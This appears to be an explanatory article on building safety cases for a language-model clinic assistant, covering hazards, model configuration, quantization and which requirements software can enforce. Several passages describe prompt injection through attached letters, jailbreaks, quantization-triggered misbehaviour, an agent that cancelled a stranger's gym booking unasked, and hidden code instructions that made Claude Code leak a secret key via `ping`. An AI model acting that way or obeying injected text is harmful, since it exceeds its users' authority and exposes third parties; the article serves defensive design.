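# Safety cases for products built on language models of varying capability

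## What a safety case for a language-model product is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This definition follows one in the British defence standard 00-56 that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes as much cited. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades, and a regulator or another reviewer judges whether the argument holds. The use and setting matter because an assistant that is acceptably safe for booking appointments at a family doctor's clinic may be unsafe for sorting patients by urgency in an emergency department, and a case written for the clinic lends little support there.

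A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives. The example of a product built on one will be an invented clinic assistant, which answers patients' messages and can book and cancel appointments and request repeat prescriptions. Its owner is choosing between two invented models. Model S is a small model whose parameters anyone can download, and the clinic would run it on its own machine. Model L is a large model that a supplier runs on its own servers. All numbers about the assistant and the two models are illustrative.

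### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a code review, a measurement or some other record that establishes a fact. The argument connects the two: Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a rule that bridges what people know or assume and the claim under investigation. A full case has many such steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a hierarchy in which each claim follows from smaller claims or from evidence, up to a single claim at the top. One small branch for the clinic assistant could read:

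- Claim: the assistant cannot cancel an appointment that belongs to anyone except the signed-in patient.
- Argument: every cancellation passes through a piece of ordinary software that compares the patient number on the appointment with that of the signed-in patient, and blocks the request if they differ.
- Evidence: a review of that software's code, and 5,000 test requests with mismatched numbers, all of which the software blocked (illustrative).

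The branch also rests on assumptions, which the writer takes as true without proving them at that point. One is that the person typing is the patient who signed in, and another is that no other route leads to the appointment diary. If a receptionist leaves a shared tablet signed in under the last patient's name, the software compares the wrong numbers, and the claim fails even though every test passed.

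A hazard is a state of the product that can lead to harm. In this branch, the hazard is that a patient doesn't have the appointment she believes she has, and the harm is late treatment. Hazards connect the whole argument to real-world harm, so a claim that isn't needed to address a hazard can be true and well supported without adding anything to the case.

### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues list the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988, the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The latest on their list is the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people and led to safety cases for high-rise housing. Safety cases came with a different kind of regulation, in which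 the regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing a design, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show how it meets the goal. This suits industries where technology changes faster than the rules can be updated.

Researchers also wrote safety cases for narrow machine-learning components such as pedestrian detectors. Interest in cases for the most advanced general-purpose models dates from 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research agenda that year. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Older industries keep the case as a working document from first design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues object that in the newer work, cases are mostly written at release.

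Language models are hard to fit into a classical safety case, which relies on predictability: engineers design to a precise specification, the same input gives the same output, and the certified version stays fixed until the next design change. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, that its behaviour shifts with the instructions and tools around it, and that a supplier may update it outside the product owner's control. They acknowledge that the older practice has long dealt with probabilities, human operators and drift. In their account, the difference is where and when uncertainty arises. For the clinic assistant, much of it arises after the design is finished, and some arises when a supplier changes Model L.

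### The model inside the product

The product's developers write instructions for the model, for example to offer appointments only within opening hours. The software around the model adds the patient's message, the list of free appointments and any letter the patient attached. The model returns either a reply to the patient or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to carry out an action, such as cancelling appointment 4471. The model has no direct access to the diary, so the booking software makes the change if it accepts the request.

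The model receives instructions and data together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in the attached letter can work as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in data the model reads.

A safety case for a model differs from one for a product, because the product contains so much besides the model. The developer's case for a model covers capabilities that would be dangerous in any setting, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hiding behaviour from testers. Habli and colleagues call this upstream safety. Their example of the evidence is a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes, which covered biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. In the evaluation, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards)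 could still draw potentially harmful help from the model.

Downstream safety concerns the use of a product for a specific purpose in a specific setting. A developer's evaluation of how a model handles weapons questions doesn't test whether a clinic's assistant cancels the wrong appointment, and a model that does very well on that evaluation could still make this mistake every day. The clinic may use the developer's results as evidence for a claim in its own safety case, but it has to check whether the developer tested with comparable instructions, data and tools.

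The line between the two documents also depends on who is making the case. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call the assurance boundary relative because the system under assurance may be a bare model or an agent (a model that plans and acts through tools) with its own guardrails, and that agent can then become one component of a larger system. If the supplier of Model L sells it with a built-in filter, the supplier's case may cover the model and filter together, while the clinic treats the pair as a single bought-in component.

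### Enforced and measured properties

An incident that Lu and Bengio retell from Australian press reports shows how flaws in the software around a model can let it cause harm. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent sent a cancellation for the first person on the list, and the gym's booking interface accepted it because it did not check who owned a reservation. The man moved to third place. He had not asked for anyone's removal and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the booking.

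A better-behaved model might not have sent that request. If the booking software had compared two customer numbers, it would have blocked the request however the model behaved. A safety case has to argue for these two kinds of protection differently.

An enforcement layer is ordinary deterministic software between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each tool call according to a policy, which is a set of written rules. An enforced property, such as the one in the cancellation claim above, holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the layer works and its assumptions are true. A measured property holds only as often as the model behaves well, and the owner knows how often that is only from tests and operating data.

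Suppose a patient asks to move her appointment because climbing stairs gives her "a weight on the ribs". The assistant should tell her to seek urgent help. Comparing numbers cannot show whether it does so, and a search for the words "chest pain" would miss her message, so the clinic can only test the assistant on messages like hers. Out of 1,000 such messages, Model S might mishandle 30 and Model L 4 (illustrative figures). The clinic needs to repeat this test each time it changes the model. The evidence for the cancellation claim still holds after a change, provided that the layer is still the only way to reach the diary and that a more capable model has found no way round it.

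Many requirements have one part that the layer can enforce and another that has to be measured. For repeat prescriptions, the layer can refuse any medicine that is not on the patient's current list, but it cannot ensure that the assistant picks the medicine on the list that the patient meant.

The distinction is based on an older one that Bloomfield and Rushby draw between "dependability" and "trustworthiness" perspectives. In the dependability perspective, simpler, well-understood systems guard the AI component, and the safety case relies little or not at all on the component's own good behaviour. The trustworthiness perspective uses training, testing and internal guardrails to justify relying on that behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two and work near the dependability end.

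Their reason is partly arithmetical. If a team has run a system for *n* hours without a failure and knows nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. A clinic needs far less reliability, but the same reasoning applies. If its assistant handles 1,000 test messages without a serious error, the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 without one is about even. At an illustrative 200 messages a day, the clinic would get through those in five days.

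Failure-free testing supports a stronger prediction when analysts understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if analysts are 95 per cent confident, from examining how a system works and how engineers built it, that it contains no faults, then *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. An enforcement layer that compares patient numbers is short enough for someone to read it through and gain that confidence. In their view, a trained model cannot be examined this way because its inner workings come out of training and stay opaque. The same amount of testing therefore supports a much stronger conclusion about the layer than about the model.

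Guards of this sort are not enough when a check requires perception. A guard for a self-driving car must know where the other cars are, which generally takes machine learning, and this is why Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are needed. The clinic's software can look up whose appointment it is in the diary, but it has no record of what a patient's message means. The number of requirements that the software can check from records it already holds largely determines how much a product's safety depends on its model.

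### The BIG argument

The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues, is the fullest plan for putting these pieces into one document. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity. An integrated case links its social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, especially by attending to context and keeping effort in proportion to risk. The plan covers AI systems "of varying capability, autonomy and criticality", from a narrow classifier to a product built on a frontier model, and always requires a case about the whole system.

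It has four parts. The top-level ethics argument rests on a system safety argument for each system involved. Each system safety argument rests on arguments about the models in that system, which are either purpose-specific or general-purpose. An optional link joins the two kinds of model argument, because developers often build a purpose-specific model on top of a general-purpose one. The table applies these parts to the clinic assistant, using invented claims.

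| Part | What it argues about | Example claim for the clinic assistant | If Model L replaces Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the trade-offs are justified | Patients who write in imperfect English get no worse service than others | Test again |
| System safety | Hazards of the whole product and the controls on them, inside and outside the intended setting | Nobody can cancel another patient's appointment | Claim stands if the enforcement layer and its assumptions do |
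| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for a defined task | With the clinic's instructions, the model recognises urgent symptoms often enough | Test again |
| General-purpose model | Capabilities and safeguards in any product | The developer has limited the model's readiness to give dangerous advice | Obtain new evidence about Model L |

One of their medical examples traces a hazard to a model's behaviour. A system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis could endanger patients by changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, too abruptly. Clinicians had made such changes in 3 per cent of the cases in the data, but the system recommended them in 35 per cent. The researchers then revised the training objective and the inputs to penalise abrupt changes and retrained the system, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent on the same cases.

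The clinic could not do this with Model L because it does not control that model's training. It would have to change the instructions, choose another model or limit what the model's outputs can do. Habli and colleagues discuss the last option for drones, where a monitor stops unexpectedly large changes of direction from reaching the propellers. This reduces the AI component's contribution to the risk of collision and may lighten the requirements on the model. An enforcement layer similarly limits what a model's outputs can do to a clinic's diary.

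Some parts of the plan are more mature than others. The system and purpose-specific parts build on methods that the York group had already published in detail. The general-purpose part adapts a recent proposal that sorts arguments by how capable the model is, and Habli and colleagues concede that such patterns are at an early stage and have not yet been independently scrutinised. All the modules are templates, so a product owner still has to supply the hazards, thresholds and evidence.

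### How far safety cases are in use

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 synthesis of research on risk management, describes adoption of safety cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested, although several leading developers refer to them in their frameworks. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These frameworks set out what a company intends to test and what it will do about the results, but they are not yet arguments that a particular system is safe.

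Bengio and colleagues also report an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that take part in the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. Most of them combine measurements with expert judgement. Few disclose their full methods or check systematically whether the controls they document match what happens in practice, and showing that match is much of what a safety case has to do. The doubts about suitability also have some basis in the older industries, which adopted safety cases without conclusive evidence that they work, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge.

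In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI published a framework on 18 November for managing the safety of frontier models throughout their life cycle.

All of this concerns companies that train models. The literature on products has more to say about how to structure a safety case than about experience with using one. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, built a set of reusable templates from them, and tried the templates on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Habli and colleagues end their paper by calling for case studies on actual AI systems, which they consider urgent.

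## Describing the product, its hazards and the model it runs

A safety case has to describe the product and its intended use, the hazards, and the model configuration before it presents any argument. The model configuration is everything that determines the model's behaviour in the product: the model and its version, the host that runs it, the numerical precision, the reasoning setting, the instructions, the tools, and the rules for routing and fallback. This step is easy to neglect, and an external review discussed in a later section found that one safety case lacked a system definition.

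### The clinic assistant

The invented clinic is a family doctors' practice in England that built its assistant itself. Patients sign in and write in free text, sometimes attaching a letter. The assistant answers questions about appointments and current prescriptions. It has tools for bookings, cancellations, repeat prescriptions and alerting staff. It should not diagnose or recommend treatment. When a message describes an emergency, it has to escalate, which means telling the patient to seek urgent help and alerting the staff member on duty.

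In the illustrative figures used from here on, the assistant handles 10,000 messages a month (about 330 a day, instead of the 200 assumed earlier), and 100 of them describe an emergency. If the assistant failed in every emergency and handled every other message correctly, it would still score 99 per cent overall, so the description has to separate emergencies from other messages.

The stated use also has legal consequences. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that turn a consultation into notes, lists triage and managing treatment among the functions that make software a medical device. Recognising emergencies is close to triage, so the clinic has to settle whether the assistant is a medical device before going further. A model may also start giving diagnoses that nobody asked for. The guidance advises makers to limit this through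 restrictive output formats, user oversight and training.

### Hazard analysis under the NHS standards

Two standards cover clinical risk in English health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. The clinic both makes and uses its product, so it needs to follow both. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) summarises the standards as requiring a clinical safety case, a hazard log that records each hazard with its controls and evidence, and monitoring once the product is in use.

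The clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty for now, under which health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Recent Acts allow a stricter duty that also covers IT suppliers, and future revisions will probably use it. NHS England's page for DCB0129, *Clinical risk management* (2018), says a consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

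The national review acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. Gigiu argues more specifically that they assume software is predictable and don't define what evidence about a model's reasoning or drift belongs in a hazard log. BMJ Group also reports that researchers found NHS organisations "systematically failing to comply" with the digital safety standards, although their survey left out primary care, which includes the clinic.

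The clinic can carry out the analysis in six steps:

1. List what the product does, who uses it and which other systems it touches. A clinical safety officer, the person responsible for clinical risk, leads the work with staff who know the clinic's routines.
2. For each function, ask what happens if the output is missing, wrong, late, about the wrong patient or something nobody requested.
3. Trace each hazard back to its causes and forward to the harm. The causes include people and ordinary software as well as the model.
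4. Estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and record where the estimate comes from.
5. Enter the controls, the evidence for each and the person responsible in the hazard log. Then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Decide what to monitor in use, and reopen the entry when an incident or a change undermines it.

NHS England's scribing guidance helps with the second and third steps. The clinical hazards it lists include missing critical information, wrong information or context, and late output. The technical risks include system outages and failed links to other software. In one example, a scribe records a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis. The clinic assistant could make a similar mistake if a patient wrote "if the rash comes back I'll need the cream again" and the model requested the cream at once. The guidance warns that users can unintentionally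 make such a product act outside its purpose by how they phrase an instruction.

One of the guidance's main controls is missing at the clinic. A practitioner reviews and approves what a scribe writes before anyone acts on it, but no member of staff reads the assistant's replies before patients do. The clinic can borrow hazards from a scribe's log, but not the risk ratings, because those assume a human check. (The details here come from the guidance's second version; NHS England published a third on 29 July 2026.)

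The analysis of the clinic assistant gives four hazards.

| Hazard | How it can arise | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| H1: acting on another patient's record | The model puts the wrong appointment number in a cancellation | Another patient loses an appointment and gets treatment late |
| H2: requesting more medicine than authorised | The model repeats a request after a timeout, or obeys a line in an attached letter that asks for double the quantity | Overdose, or a surplus of a dangerous medicine at home |
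| H3: failing to escalate an emergency | The model misses an indirect description, or the message waits while the host is down | Emergency care comes too late |
| H4: a false statement sent to a patient | The model confirms a booking that failed, or invents a dose | A missed appointment, or a wrong dose |

The clinic might start its entry for H3 from the illustrative error rates given earlier. If those rates held for all emergencies, Model S would mishandle three a month and Model L about five a year. The entry has to name the model configuration each number applies to.

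### Hosts and serving software

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, which, like Model S, anyone can download. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on a combined measure of answer quality ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100, and their accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives the mathematics gap as 12.5 points, which doesn't fit its table.) Six services ran a faster, lower-precision version, and on average they scored 9 points below the other 13 on the mathematics problems. Quick general-knowledge tests didn't show this difference, so a product maker who relied on such a test could miss it. Gao, Wang and Yu each list a company among their affiliations, so an independent repetition would be worth having.

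Hosts also differ in ways that a test of answer quality may not reveal. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used data from the last quarter of 2025, collected by a service their own company runs. They found that hosts of the same model varied in how much text they accept and in how they report errors. A host may, for example, return a wrong status code or an empty error message. If a host cut off the start of a long conversation, the assistant might never receive the patient's mention of chest pain. If the software around the model mistook an error for a normal reply, the patient could get a false confirmation.

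The program that runs the model on the host's machines also matters. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several such programs and reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems differed by 16.6 percentage points between the best program and the worst. That was an extreme case, and when two models were far apart in accuracy, the choice of program rarely changed which did better. In many cases, though, the programs disagreed on more answers than their difference in accuracy would suggest. As an illustration, suppose two programs running Model S each mishandle 30 of 1,000 emergency messages, but only 10 of those failures are the same. Their scores are equal, but they differ on 40 messages, and instructions that the clinic rewrote to fix one program's failures might not fix the other's.

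### Numerical precision

A model's parameters are numbers, and quantization stores them with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Models often come with 16 bits per parameter, but a clinic with a single graphics card may want 8 or 4.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of about the size a clinic could run itself. At 8 bits, scores on three medical question sets fell by at most 1.9 per cent of their original value. At 4 bits, the losses depended on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.0 per cent on open-ended clinical conversations overall but 26.8 per cent on the emergency conversations, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.0 per cent overall but only 2.6 per cent on the emergency conversations.

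The emergency group had only 19 conversations, and each model graded its own answers, so these figures are too weak to establish how much worse a 4-bit model is in an emergency, but they are a good reason to test emergencies separately. Twagirayezu and Mitra go further than their data when they call 8 bits "universally safe", because Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.4 per cent on the same emergency conversations at that precision. At 4 bits, this model kept its accuracy on medical questions better than most, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell by 17.8 per cent, which a clinic that checked only accuracy would have missed.

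Averages across models can hide large shifts in opposite directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refuse harmless requests. The pooled rate barely changed, from 18.6 per cent at 16 bits to 19.1 per cent at 4 bits, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in a slightly larger one. For the clinic, a rise of that size could mean that patients with ordinary questions about strong painkillers get no answer.

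A quantized model's behaviour depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit in which some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one method left 99.8 per cent of Gemma-7B's answers invalid, while four others changed the share of safe answers by less than a point. Staff would notice the broken version on the first day, but they might not notice a 15-point shift in refusals for months. Attackers can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. The clinic should therefore record the quantization method and the exact file, and test that file.

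### Reasoning setting, instructions and tools

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. More reasoning may help with a message that buries a symptom in a booking request, but it delays the reply and counts toward the host's limit on output length. If the model reaches that limit while still reasoning, the patient may get half an answer or none. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models a graduate economics exam, excluded hosts with low output limits. *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that the length of reasoning models' output differed greatly between serving programs, so the same setting doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. If the clinic turns reasoning down to save money, it has to repeat its tests, because the earlier results are evidence about the old setting.

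Instructions can change which of two models looks better. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site for comparing language models, which at first ran open-weight models without standing instructions, while commercial models usually came with their own. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage, and one of them needed custom instructions to perform comparably. If the clinic wrote its instructions for Model L and then tried them unchanged on Model S, it would partly measure how well the instructions suited each model.

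The way the product presents its tools to the model also affects how accurately the model calls them. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) compared the usual method, in which the model writes each call in a strict data format, with one in which it names the tools in ordinary language and other software interprets the text. With the second method, the average share of correct tool calls across ten models rose from 69.1 to 87.5 per cent. Open-weight models gained most, narrowing their gap with closed models from about 21 percentage points to 5. If the clinic changed the format of the prescription tool, the error rate for H2 could change even though the model stayed the same.

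### Routing and fallback

A router sends each request to one of several models or hosts, for example to the cheapest. Fallback rules switch to another model when the usual one fails or takes too long. Li and colleagues give two examples in which routing between hosts cut the cost of one model by 37.8 per cent and raised the average speed of another by about 90 per cent, compared with buying directly from the developer. They caution that these figures don't show that the hosts' answers are equally good. According to *Wrong and More Confident*, some hosts used by the routing service OpenRouter run open-weight models at reduced precision, down to 4 bits. The study logged which host answered each question. The clinic needs the same record to tell which configuration was involved in an incident.

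Every combination of model and host that can receive a patient's message is a separate configuration, and the safety case has to cover each one. Suppose the clinic runs Model L but falls back to Model S for a tenth of its messages. Of the 100 emergencies a month, Model L would receive 90 and mishandle 0.36 on average, and Model S would receive 10 and mishandle 0.30. The total is 0.66, almost half of it from Model S, whereas an estimate based on tests of Model L alone would be 0.40. The total could be higher if outages coincided with busy days.

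The clinic decides against this fallback. Instead, when the model fails to answer in time, ordinary software sends a fixed message that gives the emergency number and asks the patient to phone, then adds the conversation to the reception queue. The safety case has to cover this path too, including what happens to the queue at night.

Even with routing switched off, a customer has trouble confirming what a host is running. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models, and all the cryptographic and hardware mechanisms that protect a customer against the provider need the provider's cooperation. The model's output gives some clues. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier recognised 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did about as well as chance on the 8-billion-parameter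 version.

A customer with a reference copy of the model can compare it more closely with the hosted version. *DiFR* (2025) made this comparison for public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 output tokens (short pieces of text) from each. A large divergence may mean heavy quantization, but it may also come from a harmless difference in the markup around messages. The clinic could run such a comparison for Model S if it rented a host. It has no reference copy of Model L, so it has to rely on what the supplier says about that model.

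### What the developer's documents can supply

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports pre-release tests. The clinic can use it to find known weaknesses for the hazard log and to choose its own tests. For example, if the developer reports that the model often follows instructions hidden in documents, the clinic should add attached letters as a cause of H1 and H2.

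Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give "downstream providers", the companies that build products on those models, documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed for integration and information about training data, but not safety test results. A clinic that serves only patients in England has no claim under the Act, but a supplier that sells Model L in the EU should have the document, and the clinic can ask for it. Model S may come with less documentation, since the Act exempts models with public parameters and a free and open-source licence from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

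NHS England's scribing guidance tells buyers to ask suppliers for the DCB0129 safety case and for evidence of accuracy, including error and omission rates validated with the intended users. A supplier of a general-purpose model may have neither. The clinic, as maker, would then have to produce both for the finished assistant.

Suppose the card for Model L reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts. The developer may have tested on English emails, at the highest reasoning setting and with its own filter switched on. The clinic plans to use a medium setting and scanned letters, and its model can request medicine. To rely on the 1 per cent figure, the clinic has to compare the two configurations and, for each difference, either explain why it doesn't affect the claim or test again.

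Statistical methods may avoid some of this work. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) gives a way to estimate how far a model's scores can shift when it moves to different serving software, without grading the answers again. The estimates were accurate for an ordinary move but loose once the model was quantized, so the clinic still has to rerun its tests if it quantizes Model S.

### The two configurations

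The table gives the configurations that the clinic will compare. All entries are invented.

| Item | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Open-weight model with 8 billion parameters; the clinic keeps the exact file | The supplier's dated version, until the supplier withdraws it |
| Host | The clinic's own server | The supplier's servers, with no reseller between |
| Serving software | One program, at a version the clinic fixes | Not disclosed |
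| Numerical precision | 4 bits, by a recorded method | Not disclosed |
| Reasoning setting | Off | Medium |
| Instructions | The clinic's rules, with worked examples of emergencies | The same rules, without the examples |
| Tools | Book, cancel, request repeat prescription, alert staff | The same |
| Routing | None | None on the clinic's side; the supplier states that it uses none |
| Fallback | Fixed message and reception queue | The same |

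The clinic can check every entry for Model S on its own machine. For Model L, it has to list the undisclosed items and the supplier's statement about routing as assumptions in the safety case, and it should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to announce any changes to them. Otherwise, the supplier could change the precision without telling the clinic, and the clinic's test results would no longer describe the configuration that patients use.

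## Deciding which requirements can be enforced outside the model

The clinic cannot check everything about Model L, and this weakens every claim that depends on how the model behaves. These gaps matter much less for claims that the enforcement layer can guarantee, so the clinic has to decide early which requirements the layer can enforce.

The requirements come from the hazard log. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes finding the hazards first, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method common in aviation, and then writing constraints on data flow for software to enforce. Some requirements cannot be enforced this way, however good the software is, for reasons that computer scientists worked out long before language models.

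### What a monitor can stop

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. "Safety property" is a technical term here for a rule that some bad thing never happens, where every violation shows at a definite moment. The monitor can use information about the program's past steps and the step it is about to take, but not about later ones.

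"Never pay the same invoice twice" is a safety property. The second payment would break the rule, and the monitor can stop the program just before it. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because the confirmation might still arrive however long the monitor waits, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider's example is a seller whom a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

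Adding a deadline to a rule fixes when a violation occurs but doesn't make the rule enforceable. Schneider noticed that a monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody logs in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery follows every request within three time units, because it can only prevent actions, and if nothing has arrived as the deadline nears, it would have to stop the clock to prevent a violation. For the same reason, no software can guarantee that a nurse reads an alert within ten minutes.

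Rules about information are also hard to enforce, because whether a reply gives away a secret depends partly on what the reply would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run. Designers therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. The clinic can't check every reply for hints about another patient's illness, but it can make sure that the model never receives another patient's record. As Schneider points out, a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

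### The email and payments assistant

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents, whose actions carry data such as amounts and recipients and often cannot be undone. A check examines each action before it happens and allows, blocks or replaces it. The check enforces a rule only if it lets no violation through and leaves every compliant sequence of actions unchanged.

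Ray's theorem is that a check can do this exactly when every violation of the rule shows within a finite history of actions and the check can recognise the violation from that history, the proposed action and the facts available to it. The payment rule can't be enforced this way. The check must allow the payment, or it would alter the compliant sequence "pay, confirm", but if no confirmation follows, the money has already gone. Some older theoretical monitors could hold the payment back until the confirmation came, but that works only for actions that can wait. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action would alter a compliant sequence and an equivalent payment would create the same problem.

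Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a cap in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

Suppose the cap is £500, the assistant has sent a plumber £300 today, and it now proposes to send him another £250. The check adds the two amounts, gets £550 and blocks the transfer. It needs a running total for each recipient and day, the amount of the proposed transfer, and the date. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because if the model supplied it, the model could label the transfer as tomorrow's and start a new total. The revocation rule needs only a record from the user's own controls that the user has withdrawn access.

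Software can enforce only half of the email rule exactly. It can compare the recipient with the approved list, but whether the text contains personal data depends on what the text means. A search for phone numbers and postcodes would miss "the woman in the corner flat who had the operation in May", which identifies her to her neighbours. The designer could have a classifier judge the text, but the check would then enforce a different rule, against sending anything the classifier flags. The theorem assumes that the check receives correct facts, so it does not cover personal data that the classifier misses, which would still be sent.

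The designer can also set a stricter rule that forbids all email to people who are not on the list. Software can enforce this rule exactly because it no longer has to assess the text, but the assistant then can't send a stranger directions to the office.

### Four questions about each requirement

The theory can be turned into four questions for the person who writes the safety case.

1. Does the requirement concern an action or a meaning? "Cancel only the signed-in patient's appointments" concerns a tool call with a number in it. "Give no harmful advice" concerns what a text means to its reader. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the point that the meaning of words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context, which puts them beyond formal policy languages.
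2. Does the software have the facts it needs, from a source that neither the model nor an outsider can alter? The diary and the sign-in record usually qualify. An attached letter doesn't, and neither does the model's own summary of what the patient agreed to.
3. Can the software stop the action in time? It can refuse a booking or hold back a message. It cannot recall a message that the patient has read or hurry a nurse.
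4. Can someone write the rule exactly, so that two people who apply it to the same case always agree?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the requirement as written is not an enforced property. Part of it, or a stricter version of it, may still be enforceable, and the writer should check for both before classing the whole requirement as measured.

Many teams have trouble wording requirements exactly. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. Sixty-one per cent stated no requirements at all, and another 24 per cent gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". The few benchmarks with checkable rules all concerned agents with a narrow job. One such rule bars an airline's agent from helping with a booking once the customer has flown any part of it.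 A clinic's messaging assistant also has a narrow job, which should make its rules easier to write.

Hong and colleagues then took three benchmarks that do have checkable rules, one of them medical, and found that ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements. Simple checks, mostly on the details of a tool call, were enough for 95 per cent of those. A product owner can expect a lower share, because the benchmark designers had already made their requirements precise. The percentage also isn't weighted by harm, and the requirements that software can't enforce at the clinic include recognising emergencies.

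A precisely stated rule can still fail to do what its writers intended. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and ping an address that contained it. The address lookup then sent the key to the attacker. The approval check worked as designed, but its list of commands didn't enforce the requirement that no secret leave the machine.

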